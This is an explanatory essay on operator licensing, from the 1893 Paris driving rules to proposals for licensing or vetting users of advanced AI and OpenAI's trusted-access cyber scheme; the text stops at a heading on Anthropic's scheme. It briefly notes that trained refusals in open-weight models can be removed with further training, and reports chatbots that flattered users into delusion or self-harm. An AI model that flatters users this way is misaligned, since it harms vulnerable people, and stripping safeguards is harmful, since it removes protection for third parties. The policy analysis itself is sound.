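# Licensing and minimum competence standards for operating dangerous technology, from cars to general-purpose AI

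## How societies control who operates dangerous machines, and how

An operator licence is official permission for a named person to operate a machine. The person usually has to pass a competence test, which examines what they know or can do, and the authority that granted the licence can take it back. Car drivers, pilots, radio amateurs and the staff who run nuclear reactors all need a licence, but cyclists and people who use artificial intelligence (AI) do not. People now disagree about whether users of advanced AI should have to show competence first. One proposal is to test every user. Others would check only the people who want dangerous capabilities, make employers and professions responsible for users' competence, regulate the companies that build the systems, or leave access open and rely on liability for harm. Each proposal has precedents in how governments treat older machines.

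### The three instruments

Governments have three main ways to control the use of a dangerous machine, and driving involves all of them. Standard controls have the same place, shape and effect on every machine of a kind, so a driver who changes cars will still find the brake to the left of the accelerator, and it will do the same thing. Operating rules govern how people use the machine once they are allowed to, such as speed limits, which side of the road to drive on, and the duty to stop at a red light. Operator licences determine who may drive.

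None of these measures does much good alone. If the pedals were arranged differently in each car, a driving test in one would be poor evidence of a driver's skill in another. A red light protects people only if drivers know what it means and can find the brake without looking. A speed limit does little to restrain drivers if the police cannot identify them and the courts cannot ban them.

### From the Paris ordinance to the compulsory test

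Paris applied all three instruments to motoring while cars were still rare. A police ordinance by Louis Lépine, the recently appointed head of the Paris force, took effect on 14 August 1893. It limited speeds to 12 km/h in built-up areas and 20 km/h on country roads, and MoneyWeek's *14 August 1893* credits it with the world's first driving test and first driving licence, the *certificat de capacité*. It also made cars traceable by requiring each to carry a metal plate with its owner's name and address and a number. Transportation History's *1893* (2019) quotes the requirement that the plate "shall never be hidden".

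A national decree of 10 March 1899 built on the Paris rules. It set technical requirements for the brakes, the steering and the arrangement of the controls, required official approval before a vehicle went into service, required drivers to pass an examination for a permit, and limited speeds to 20 km/h in town and 30 km/h in open country (Orselli, 2009, *Il y a cent ans, la naissance du Code de la route*). France at the time had about 2,500 cars and 8,000 lighter motor vehicles, against 1.6 million private horse-drawn carriages, so the state acted long before most people had any prospect of owning a car. When a driver named Labonne lost his certificate and challenged the rules, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld them in *Labonne* (1919), holding that the dangers of motoring justified requiring every driver to carry proof of capacity.

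Regulators who cannot change a machine's design may try to change the rules for using it, as a French commission did while drafting a highway code. French traffic kept to the right, but carmakers also put the driver on the right, where coachmen had sat so that they could swing their whips clear of their passengers. A driver sitting there, stuck behind a cart, could not see whether the road ahead was free. Émile Massard, who reported on traffic to the Paris city council in 1910, gave an accident rate of 1.5% for taxis with the driver on the left and 6 to 7% for taxis with the driver on the right, though he was a fervent campaigner for the left-hand seat. Manufacturers refused to move the seat because their customers liked it on the right. According to Orselli, the commission gave way and voted, by a majority of one, to make France drive on the left instead. Local councils rejected the idea.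 In the Loiret, south of Paris, 287 of 307 communes voted against it.

Britain's first driving licence required no test. Under the UK Parliament's *Motor Car Act 1903*, a council had to grant a licence to any resident who applied, paid five shillings and was at least 17 (14 for a motorcycle), unless a court had disqualified the applicant. The licence could not keep bad drivers from starting, but together with compulsory number plates it gave the police a way to find dangerous drivers and the courts a way to get them off the road. Drivers had to produce it when a constable asked, courts wrote convictions on it, and a court could suspend it for any driving offence more serious than a first or second case of simple speeding.

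Operating rules were also hard to enforce. So many British drivers ignored the 20 mph limit, and their cases clogged the courts so badly, that Parliament abolished it in 1930, according to Heritage Calling (2021). French authorities had stopped checking speeds in open country about twenty years earlier. Parliament also made third-party insurance compulsory in 1930, and the first *Highway Code* followed in 1931. The Road Traffic Act 1934 then restored a speed limit, set at 30 mph in built-up areas, and made the driving test compulsory. From 1 June 1935, everyone who had started driving on or after 1 April 1934 had to pass the test, according to The AA's *Test 90th Anniversary* (2025). Drivers who had started earlier kept their licences without taking it.

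US states introduced tests for ordinary drivers one by one between 1908 and 1959, and in much of the country mass motoring began well before testing. The federal table *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997) dates the first licence laws to 1903, in Massachusetts and Missouri, and the first examination of ordinary drivers to 1908, in Rhode Island. Massachusetts began examining chauffeurs in 1907, thirteen years before it examined everyone else, and New York, Oregon and Michigan also passed laws for chauffeurs before they licensed the general public. Ten states introduced the licence and the examination in the same year, while Missouri introduced them 49 years apart. At the end of 1935, the year Britain made its test compulsory, 20 of the 48 states examined their drivers. South Dakota was the last state to introduce either requirement, with a licence in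 1954 and an examination in 1959. The Federal Highway Administration's note *Driver Licensing* confirms that every state has required both since then.

### The parts of a modern driving licence

A driving licence combines requirements that governments added at different times to deal with different risks. The British licence is typical enough to serve as an example.

The oldest part of driver licensing is identification, which addresses the risk that a driver does harm and disappears, or keeps driving after a ban. A licence connects a driver to a record, and police may ask to see it along with proof of insurance and, for most older cars, a certificate of roadworthiness. Drivers who don't have these papers with them may have to take them to a police station within seven days, according to the government's guide *Legal obligations of drivers and riders*.

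Most people can start learning to drive at 17. The minimum age addresses immaturity, which a short test may well not reveal. Medical rules address the risk that a skilled driver has a seizure or can no longer see properly. These rules depend heavily on honesty. Drivers must report any condition that might affect their driving or face a fine of up to £1,000, and *Medical conditions, disabilities and driving* tells them to surrender their licence if a doctor orders them to stop driving for three months or more. But an examiner checks eyesight directly, and a candidate who cannot read a modern number plate at 20 metres fails immediately.

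The knowledge test, which Britain added only in 1996, is meant to screen out people who don't know the rules. Candidates need 43 marks out of 50 on multiple-choice questions and 44 out of 75 on a separate hazard-perception part, which measures how soon they notice a danger developing on film. According to *Theory test*, a pass lasts two years, and anyone who has not passed the practical test by then must take the theory test again. The examiners want candidates' knowledge to be fresh when they start to drive alone.

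The practical test exists because someone can know every rule and still be unable to steer a car through traffic. It lasts about 40 minutes. According to *What happens during the test*, the candidate answers two questions about vehicle safety, drives in varied traffic, carries out a reversing manoeuvre and spends around 20 minutes following road signs or a sat nav without step-by-step instructions. Examiners do not publish the routes, so candidates cannot rehearse them. A wrong turning is not a fault, because the examiner is judging safety, not navigation. The AA puts the 2025 pass rate at 49%, so the test does filter candidates, but it has gaps, including motorways.

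Passing a driving test qualifies a person to drive only certain classes of vehicle. A car licence does not cover buses or heavy lorries, because larger vehicles handle differently and do more damage. Bus and lorry drivers must meet higher medical and eyesight standards, and applicants for a bus licence must also declare criminal convictions unrelated to driving. Requiring this declaration is a form of vetting, which means checking who a person is, whom they work for and what they intend, without testing their skill.

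Compulsory insurance pays for harm that other controls fail to prevent. A driver who injures someone may not have the money to compensate them, so the law requires insurance against harm to third parties before the car goes on the road.

Penalty points and withdrawal are meant for people who can drive safely and choose not to. Offences carry between 1 and 11 points, depending on how serious they are. A driver who collects 12 within three years faces a six-month ban, which rises to a year for a second disqualification in three years and to two years for a third, as *Driving disqualifications* explains; the court may also order a new test. A new driver who gets six points within two years of passing loses the licence and, according to *Penalty points (endorsements)*, must start again with a provisional licence and pass both tests. The points system thus corrects the test's prediction of how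 a driver will behave. Many studies have examined how far the test and the points system reduce accidents.

Some governments go further and lift restrictions on new drivers only in stages, a system called graduated licensing. Northern Ireland set 1 October 2026 as the start date for its version. Learners there must complete a training programme and a logbook. nidirect's *Graduated Driver Licensing for newly qualified drivers* (2026) explains that new drivers must display an "R" plate for two years and face limits on night-time driving and passengers. The infrastructure minister, Liz Kimmins, said the aim was drivers "who are safe, and not just technically competent", according to 4ni's *Countdown Continues To Graduated Driver Licensing* (2026). Collisions caused by car drivers aged 17 to 23 killed or seriously injured 164 people in Northern Ireland in 2024, and nearly all fully licensed drivers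 of that age passed their test recently.

### Other machines

Licences for other machines combine the same parts in very different proportions. The table gives current British rules for cars, and US or Canadian rules as they stood in 2025 for the other machines.

| Machine | Who gives permission | Age and health | Test | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (Great Britain) | Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency | 17 for most learners; eyesight check; duty to report medical conditions | Theory test in two parts; about 40 minutes' driving with an examiner | Ban at 12 points in three years; new drivers lose the licence at 6 |
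| Private aeroplane (US) | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 17; medical certificate, or a simpler scheme based on a doctor's examination | Written test, then an oral and flight test, after at least 40 hours' flying | Review with an instructor every two years; extra type rating for jets and for aircraft over 12,500 lb |
| Reactor control room (US) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Medical examination, repeated every two years | Written examination; operating test with a simulator and a walk through the plant | Valid for one named facility and for six years; operating test every year, written requalification at least every two |
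| Recreational drone (US) | FAA, through approved test providers | No medical check | Free online safety test; flyers can correct wrong answers until they pass | No renewal of the test; registration for drones over 250 g |
| Amateur radio, entry level (US) | Federal Communications Commission | No minimum age, no medical check | 26 correct answers out of 35; no practical test | Renewal every ten years; harder examinations open more frequencies |
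| Forklift at work (US) | The employer, under federal workplace-safety rules | 18 in most workplaces | Instruction, practical training and an evaluation on the job | New evaluation at least every three years; retraining after an accident or near miss |
| Rifle or shotgun (Canada) | Royal Canadian Mounted Police and provincial firearms officers | 18 for a full licence; background check that covers violence and mental health | Safety course with a written and a practical test | Renewal every five years; continuous checks against police records |

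One pattern in the table is that licences are narrower for machines whose controls are less standard. A car licence covers almost any car, because cars have nearly the same controls and respond in nearly the same way. Aircraft differ more. An ordinary pilot's certificate covers a broad class of light aeroplanes, but commanding an airliner requires a type rating, earned through training and a flight test on that particular model. Reactor control rooms differ so much that the commission licenses an operator for one facility only.

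The difficulty of a licensing test depends mostly on how much a mistake could harm other people. Nuclear reactor operators take exams throughout their careers, and much of the testing covers emergencies that most of them will face only in a simulator. The test for hobby drone pilots is practically impossible to fail. It works more like a compulsory lesson, which makes sure they have at least read the rules about airports and height limits before they fly.

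An amateur radio transmitter seldom injures anybody, but a careless operator can unknowingly interfere with other people's communications over long distances. Amateurs may also build and modify their own equipment, so the regulator has no approved design to rely on and examines the person instead.

The US government does not test forklift operators. The law gives that duty to employers, who know the warehouse, the loads and the model of truck, and holds them responsible if an untrained worker drives one. Firearms carry a much greater risk than the other machines that the owner intends harm. A safety course cannot prevent this, so in addition to a competence test, Canada requires background checks, personal references and a waiting period for first-time applicants.

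### Machines that need no licence

A person in the United States can fly a small powered aircraft without a licence, medical certificate or test if it qualifies as an ultralight vehicle under FAA rules. It must have a single seat, weigh less than 254 pounds empty, carry no more than five US gallons of fuel and be unable to exceed 55 knots in level flight. The pilot may fly it only for sport or recreation.

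When a dangerous machine is exempt from licensing, the usual reason is that the risk falls mainly on its operator. An ultralight aircraft has one seat, so it carries no passengers, and it is so light and slow that it can do only limited damage to whatever it hits. The pilot has chosen to take the risk. Much the same reasoning applies to using a chainsaw in a private garden or riding a mountain bike. The FAA still protects other people by barring ultralight pilots from flying over towns or crowds and restricting them to daylight or, with a warning light, twilight. The weight and speed limits partly replace a test, because a bad pilot in such a light, slow machine endangers few others.

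Bicycles came under regulation slowly. France, Orselli notes, left them without national rules for some thirty years, though it regulated cars almost at once. Britain made rear reflectors compulsory for cyclists in the 1934 Act and brakes around 1950, and has never required a cyclist to pass a test. The exemption from testing is a judgement about who bears the risk, and it can change if the machine changes. British law treats a faster bicycle with a powerful enough motor as a moped or motorcycle, and its rider needs a licence.

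### What "licence" means

Two kinds of licence are easy to confuse in discussions of AI. An operator licence permits a person to use a machine. A licence to develop or sell permits a company to build a product or put it on the market, and depends on the qualities of the product and the firm. In aviation, the FAA certifies the design of an airliner and, separately, the pilot who flies it. In nuclear power, one regulator licenses both the plant's owner and the people at the controls. Either check can fail without the other, as when a well-trained crew flies a badly designed aircraft.

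A software licence is permission from a copyright holder to copy, run or change a program on terms the holder chooses. Nobody examines the user, and the remedy for a breach is usually a civil claim. Many AI models come with such licences, some of which forbid particular uses, so a model may be "licensed" even though no regulator has reviewed it and no one has tested its user.

### General-purpose AI

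A general-purpose AI is a model that performs many kinds of task on request, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on enormous amounts of text and other data. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the model drafts a contract, explains a diagnosis or writes a program. When connected to other software, it can also carry out a long series of actions by itself. People can access these models in two ways. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send it requests through a website, an app or their own programs. The company can see who has an account and can close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model without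 the developer's permission or supervision.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to decline requests such as how to make a nerve agent, and many also run separate programs that screen requests and answers and look for patterns of misuse across accounts. A hosted service can have all of these safeguards, and its operator can tighten them overnight or loosen them for chosen users. If a law required it, the operator could also ask for proof of competence before opening an account, much as a car-hire firm asks for a driving licence. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer gets only the refusals trained into the weights, and can often remove those with a modest amount of further training. The developer cannot recall the copy, and nobody is in a position to ask a person who already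 has the weights for proof of competence.

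## The case for testing every user of advanced AI

Supporters of a universal licence argue that advanced AI resembles driving in the respects that justify a driving test. Their reasoning is much the same as that of the philosopher Hugh LaFollette, who set out conditions for licensing any activity in *Licensing Parents* (1980) to argue that the state should license people to raise children.

### When an activity should need a licence

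Driving, medicine, law and pharmacy can all harm other people, and all require some competence to do safely. LaFollette argues that these two facts make licensing desirable in principle. If there is also a moderately reliable way to determine who is competent, he concludes that the state should require a licence, all things considered.

LaFollette requires a test to be only "moderately" reliable, as the driving test is. Some capable drivers freeze in it, some poor ones get lucky, and it does not cover a driver's sense of responsibility. Societies keep it because the alternative is to let everyone drive. LaFollette does say that if a procedure sorts people badly enough, the state should stop licensing the activity until it has a better one. But he asks less of a test than critics often assume. A parenting test would only have to identify very bad parents, and people agree much more readily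 about which parents are very bad than about which are good.

Any licensing requirement restrains people who have not yet harmed anyone. LaFollette accepts this when the restraint is small compared with the harm it prevents and people who fail can easily try again. He also argues that refusing someone a licence does not violate their rights, because people have a right to drive or practise medicine only if they are competent.

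This last argument is harder to apply to AI. LaFollette considers the objection that people need no licence to speak or worship, and replies that even those rights have limits, since the law forbids slander and human sacrifice. But slander law punishes people for what they have said, without requiring them to pass a test before they speak. People use general-purpose AI largely to read, write and ask questions, so a test for using it is more like a test for speaking than a driving test is. Supporters can answer that most of their proposals leave weaker systems open to everyone.

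### How AI might meet the conditions

The easiest point to establish is that AI can harm other people. In their 2023 TIME article, *What We Can Learn About Regulating AI from the Military*, Emelia Probasco and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mention users who impersonate public figures or harass private citizens. A careless user can do harm too, particularly with an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. RealistSec's *The Autonomous License Compact*, a proposal posted on the software site GitHub in 2026, describes a user whose agent creates a second agent to do specialist work. The second creates a third, which leaks private data or breaks a contract. The user may not know that the third agent exists.

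*The Competence Gate* (2026), a position paper on a personal blog, lists fourteen cases from 2021 to 2025, most of them involving chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, dependence or suicidal thoughts. The cases are disturbing but fit LaFollette's first condition less well than they seem to, because only three involve a user who killed or planned to kill someone else. In most of the others the user was the victim, and governments usually don't require a license to operate a machine that mainly endangers its operator, such as an ultralight aircraft. Three of the dead were aged 13 to 16, and an age limit would have addressed their situation more directly than a test.

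Supporters of testing argue that although anyone who can type can get an answer from a chatbot, using one safely takes skill in judging the answer. Probasco and Murdick give the example of a well-meaning lawyer who uses ChatGPT to prepare a legal brief without understanding the tool's limits. *The Competence Gate* gives the most weight to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and attributes it to training that rewards answers people approve of. A filter lets through a flattering reply to a deluded question because the reply breaks no content rule, and whether it does harm depends on who reads it.

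*The Competence Gate* draws a stronger conclusion from this, that no setting makes a model both sharp for skilled users and harmless for reckless ones, so safety has to come from the user. If that were true, the case for a test would be very strong, because better engineering could not replace it. The paper estimates that safety training lowers scores on standard benchmarks by 5 to 15%, and says that originality and judgement suffer most. But a loss of that size would not show that developers are unable to make models less flattering. The paper grants that its argument would not apply to a model that flagged its own uncertainty, but claims that companies competing for users' attention will not build one. That is a prediction about how companies will behave, which regulation could change.

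It also considers letting the model assess its users and adjust how frank it is with each one, but rejects the idea because a model that tends to flatter people would also flatter them about their competence. An outside examiner would avoid that problem.

Supporters have proposed two main kinds of test. *The Competence Gate* would test whether candidates notice when a model is confidently wrong, and whether they check claims that please them. It would not measure intelligence, since clever people can be credulous too. RealistSec would ask users of agents about legal liability, how one agent creates another, and how to set permissions and provide a way to shut the system down. It models its test on the quiz that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority makes trading platforms give customers before they buy complex crypto assets. According to RealistSec, customers must wait 24 hours after two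 failures and get at most six attempts. Either test would be cheap to run. Judging whether a pass would predict safer use requires evidence about how well people can learn and demonstrate these skills.

### The AI driver's licence

In 2024 the user joshua w posted a worked-out plan for an "AI driver's licence" on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk. Its authors wanted to fill a gap. Most proposals for AI licensing, including one from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, concern the companies that develop powerful models. Theirs leaves developers to other laws and puts duties on users and on the companies that give them access. A user would have to hold a licence before using an advanced system, and the company would have to check for one. Both would face penalties for failing to comply, though the authors do not say how large. (They call these companies "deployers".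 In EU law a deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system in a professional capacity.)

The plan covers every system in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act of 2024. This gives lawmakers a ready definition, but it suits the plan's purpose badly. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what they are for, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A general chatbot is not high-risk under the Act merely because it could help somebody plan an attack. A recruiter using a screening tool would therefore need a licence, but the requirement could miss the misuse that the authors most want to prevent. They acknowledge that the category may need to be reconsidered.

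An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would set the requirements for the licence, so that each country would not have to write its own and the results would be consistent. Several countries have already written ISO's standard for medical-device manufacturing into their laws. Independent organisations would teach the course and issue the licences, while governments would audit those organisations and inspect the AI companies.

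Getting the licence would take about five to twelve hours of online study and examination. The syllabus would cover safe and ethical use, but the authors leave its contents to later work. They model the licence on CITI's online research ethics course, which researchers must pass before PhysioNet, a data service from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, will share patient records with them. Fees would be low, and a government might pay them at first so that people had less reason to evade the system. The licence would be permanent, although the authors say rapid progress in AI might make an expiry date wise.

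The plan would not require background checks. The authors compare it with firearms licensing and accept that background checks are useful there, but they expect checks on AI users to cost too much, take too long and meet too much resistance. This leaves a central gap, because the plan mainly targets misuse, much of which is deliberate, and a person who intends harm can pass an ethics examination. The authors also limit their preference for omitting checks to the AI of the time, defined as models no more capable than GPT-4o or Claude Opus. Models in 2026 are far more capable, so by the authors' own reasoning, whether to require background checks is an open question again.

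Finally, one class of licence would cover every advanced system. The authors expect types of AI to change too quickly for each to have its own licence, as lorries do. They also cite research on gun laws by Siegel and colleagues, who found that controlling who may have a gun works better than controlling which guns people may have. That finding supports checks on people, but the plan rules out the kind of check that gun laws use.

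The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, uses the driving comparison to argue against general AI training of this sort. It points out that a child's ride-on toy car and an SUV both have four wheels and a steering wheel, yet lessons about wheels and steering would do little to reduce the risks of either. The objection is right about part of the training. *The Competence Gate* calls for users to have the habit of checking agreeable answers and enough knowledge of a subject to recognise a wrong one. The habit may well carry over from one system to another, but the knowledge is specific to a subject. Someone who can spot a false legal citation may have no idea whether a drug dose is wrong, so a single licence could test only the habit.

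### Qualification on the military model

Probasco and Murdick start with the US military, which hands extremely dangerous machines to young and often inexperienced people. The great majority of American service members are under 30. Probasco and Murdick write that the military manages the risk by regulating the technology, the people who use it and the units they belong to.

Service members must complete courses, apprenticeships and oral examinations before they may steer a ship, fire a weapon or, in some cases, do maintenance. The requirements depend on how complicated and lethal the system is and how much the person will decide alone. Standard procedures and checklists then guard against the mistakes that qualified people make when they are tired, bored or under stress. The LessWrong plan has no equivalent safeguards. It tests users once and relies on them to apply what they know even in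 those conditions.

Units must qualify as well as individuals. An aircraft carrier's crew and the pilots assigned to it must show together that they can operate safely, since good pilots and a good crew can still work badly as a team. Even an officer authorised to release weapons must ask the ship's captain before launching certain kinds. Under similar rules for AI, an organisation running a critical system would have to qualify in its own right, and a trained user might need a named superior's approval for an especially consequential decision.

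For the riskiest work, such as designing biological agents, Probasco and Murdick suggest giving each user a unique number, like a driving licence number or the identifier assigned to American health-care providers. Courts, police and professional bodies could then trace misuse to a person. Probasco and Murdick would vet users as well as train them, which addresses the malicious users whom the LessWrong plan lets through.

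The comparison is weakest on enforcement. A navy owns its ships, employs their crews and can court-martial anyone who ignores the rules. Probasco and Murdick concede that this power is unique, but argue that regulation, economic incentives and the business value of qualified staff could get civilians to qualify, as people already do in health care, finance and policing. Those fields all have employers or professional bodies, but someone using a chatbot at home has no unit to qualify with or captain to ask, so only the individual test and the user number would apply to them.

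### Later proposals

Many of the more recent calls for an "AI driver's licence" are about education. In *High schoolers now need an AI driver's license too*, published in 2025, a teacher with 21 years' experience says students should learn to choose a goal, use the tools, understand how they work and discuss the rules, including when to turn AI off. The licence is a classroom framework, and no student would lose access for lack of one. In *Do we need "licence" to use AI chatbots like ChatGPT?*, Al Hamadi, who directs a cybersecurity programme at the University of Dubai, takes a position between teaching and licensing. Al Hamadi compares such a licence to a driver's but concludes that an accessible certificate might be enough, without an official licence for every user.

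Briefly's *Do We Need a Driver's License to Use AI?* quotes an October 2025 *Psychology Today* article in which Cornelia Walther says a meaningful licence would require "double literacy". Human literacy includes critical thinking, ethical reasoning and awareness of one's own limits. Algorithmic literacy is an understanding of how AI works, including the biases in its training data and its tendency to invent facts. An examiner could test algorithmic literacy with ordinary questions. Ethical reasoning is much harder to mark, and a candidate can recite the right answer without meaning to act on it.

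Walther's historical argument also counts against testing every user. Walther writes that the United States adopted vehicle safety standards in 1966, a year in which 49,000 Americans died in car accidents, and describes mandatory driving licences as the solution. But every state already tested its drivers by then. The 1966 reform regulated cars and their makers because licensed drivers were still dying in large numbers.

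By 2026 some writers were stressing how few restrictions there were on public use of AI. Stansbury (2026) complained in *The age of AI companionship is here. We're not ready for it* that society had attached "almost no meaningful thresholds" to the use of chatbots that people encounter at vulnerable moments.

RealistSec proposes a threshold that depends on what the user wants the AI to do. Anyone could use a heavily safeguarded public service, but a person who wanted to run autonomous agents outside a test environment would have to prove their identity and pass the competence test. No degree would be necessary, and a 17-year-old who passed would get the same access as a senior engineer at Google. Junior developers could build agents without a licence, but a licensed colleague would have to review and release them, much as a professional engineer signs off a junior's drawings. Companies would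 need operating permits and, for riskier uses, insurance.

RealistSec presents the licence as an upgrade that would give users more capable tools and fewer refusals. AI companies that checked licences would be protected from liability for what licensed users' agents did. This gives both users and companies a reason to cooperate, which the LessWrong plan does not. But a company protected from liability has less reason to make its agents safe. Revoking a licence would soon cut off the operator's agents, because they would need fresh permission every 15 minutes to keep using the company's model, although any simple programs they had already started might keep running.

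*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) could provide a finer scale for such a licence. It sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper proposes using the levels to certify agents, not people, but the skills a user needs also change from level to level. An operator directs the work and has to judge each result as it arrives, while an observer mostly watches and has to set sound limits in advance and recognise when to intervene. Passing a test for one role would be little evidence of competence in the other, which is a reason to prefer something like a pilot's type rating to a single licence for all AI.

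### Limits that the authors concede

The LessWrong plan states that it does not address the existential risks of advanced AI. A licence changes how people use a model, but the model may still behave dangerously when a careful, well-trained person is using it. The plan proposes the licence as one layer among several, alongside separate rules for developers.

They also say that the plan relies heavily on international adoption. If one country required a licence and its neighbours did not, users could turn to a foreign service. An expensive or tedious licence might drive them to a black market, so the authors want the course to be short and cheap. RealistSec admits that its check cannot reach people who run open-weight models on their own machines. It estimates that well over 90% of autonomous agents depend on a few large providers, and argues that unlicensed drivers do not make the driving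 test pointless. How much evasion a licensing scheme can withstand depends on whether the evaders are also the most dangerous users. Probasco and Murdick concede that qualifications may only hinder people intent on harm, not stop them, and could also make the field of practitioners less diverse.

### Would the test measure skill or obedience?

A commenter on the LessWrong post rejected the plan outright, arguing that all licensing rests on the threat of force and that this licence would not even produce expertise. The commenter predicted that interest groups would press a committee to fill the test with arbitrary rules, and that established companies would use it to keep out competitors. An international body would be worse, in the commenter's view, because it would give China and Russia a say in what software people elsewhere may use.

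To a similar objection about licensing parents, that officials would fail applicants whose views they disliked, LaFollette replied that officials can abuse any test, including the driving test, and that this is a reason to allow appeals and repeated attempts, preferably with different examiners. These safeguards work against a biased examiner but do less against a biased syllabus, because an applicant who retakes the test faces the same questions every time.

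LaFollette offers a better answer in his proposal for building a test. He suggests giving a set of tests to all prospective parents, following the families, and seeing which results correlate with later abuse or neglect. A government could develop an AI test the same way, letting everyone through at first, recording their scores and comparing them with later incidents. It could then drop questions that did not predict harm, including any that only measured agreement with a committee. Probasco and Murdick's first steps would supply some of what this needs, since they want trusted bodies to collect reports of AI harm and regulators to run pilots in different places before settling on a system.

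Such a trial would take years, and the models would change while it ran. It would also have to guard against the opposite failure, an examination that is too easy. The LessWrong post predicts that if independent organisations issue the licences, the cheapest and most convenient ones will do best. It counts this as an advantage, but candidates choosing between examiners have an incentive to pick the one who passes nearly everybody.

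## The case for vetting only the users of dangerous capabilities

Most people use general-purpose AI to write letters, summarise documents or fix a spreadsheet, and their mistakes rarely hurt a stranger. A few of the models' abilities are much more dangerous, especially finding ways to break into computer systems and giving expert help with biology. Some people would therefore leave ordinary use open to everyone and restrict those abilities to vetted users. They see little point in making millions of ordinary users take a competence test to slow down a small number of attackers, many of whom could pass it.

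They favour trusted access, in which an AI company loosens the safeguards on a user's account once the user has been vetted. Unlike the universal licence, trusted access already exists. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run schemes for cybersecurity and are building others for biology.

Cybersecurity shows most clearly why a company might check the user instead of just filtering the request. Someone who wants to fix a flaw in a program first has to find it, and often has to write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) to prove that it matters. An attacker takes the same steps. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from either. A filter that relies only on those words must allow both people or block both. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber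 defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

### Structured access and "know your customer"

The idea grew out of a debate about whether developers should publish their models. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane described an option between releasing a model's parameters and keeping the model secret. The developer could host the model and use the interface to control what each user can do with it. Trusted access depends on this arrangement.

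The method of checking comes from banking, where "know your customer" (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who a customer is and what their business is, and then watch for transactions that don't fit. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar rules for AI in a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Their rules would apply to companies renting enough computing power to train an advanced model. The firm that rented out the computers would check these customers and report high-risk cases to the government. People who only typed questions into a chatbot would not be checked.

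The 2026 schemes vet the user. Banks check their customers because the law requires it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have largely written their own criteria.

### OpenAI's scheme, from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could complete an automated identity check to get fewer interruptions in security work. Teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Trusted users still could not use the model to steal data, create or spread malware, or test systems destructively or without permission.

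In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the scheme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's main model further trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The model could, for example, examine a compiled program for signs of malware without the source code. It went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Most of the participants named two days later in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were large companies, including Bank of America, Cisco and CrowdStrike.

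Since August the scheme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters that screen requests, and OpenAI recommends it to most defenders for jobs such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for cybersecurity. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models complied with advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model of the time, complied with 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, complied with 95.0%. A Blue user who needed a working exploit therefore got almost nothing more than the public did, though OpenAI wasn't measuring how useful Blue is for analysing malware.

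With a few exceptions, individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and register a physical security key. OpenAI checks their identity through the verification firm Persona. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check covers a government ID, KYC checks and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device. An organisation applies through an administrator, who may have to describe the organisation's security capabilities and planned work. OpenAI also weighs the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and warns that buying a contract does not guarantee access.

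Under any vetting system, a criminal who cannot pass the check can try to steal the account of somebody who did. The security key addresses this weakness because, unlike a password, the secret on a qualifying key cannot leave the device. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for individuals and then moved it to 1 October.

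The effect of approval depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, requires a separate approval as well as Red, and organisations that connect their own software to it must do so from internet addresses on an agreed list. Approved users have the ordinary safeguards until they switch Daybreak on, and some refusals remain in both tiers. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

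With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added closer supervision. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the model checks in with the company more often when a user requests something high-risk, and that OpenAI does more to watch for rule-breaking. Such supervision has drawbacks for users. In the autumn, OpenAI told Blue users with personal accounts that it would use their session data to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers objected that they would be helping to train a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then said that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

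An individual can lose access to Blue by dropping the required plan, switching off the account protections or removing the last qualifying key. Fixing the problem does not restore access automatically. Someone who lost it over account security has to verify their identity again, and OpenAI does not promise to approve them a second time.

### Anthropic's scheme, from Project Glasswing to three tiers

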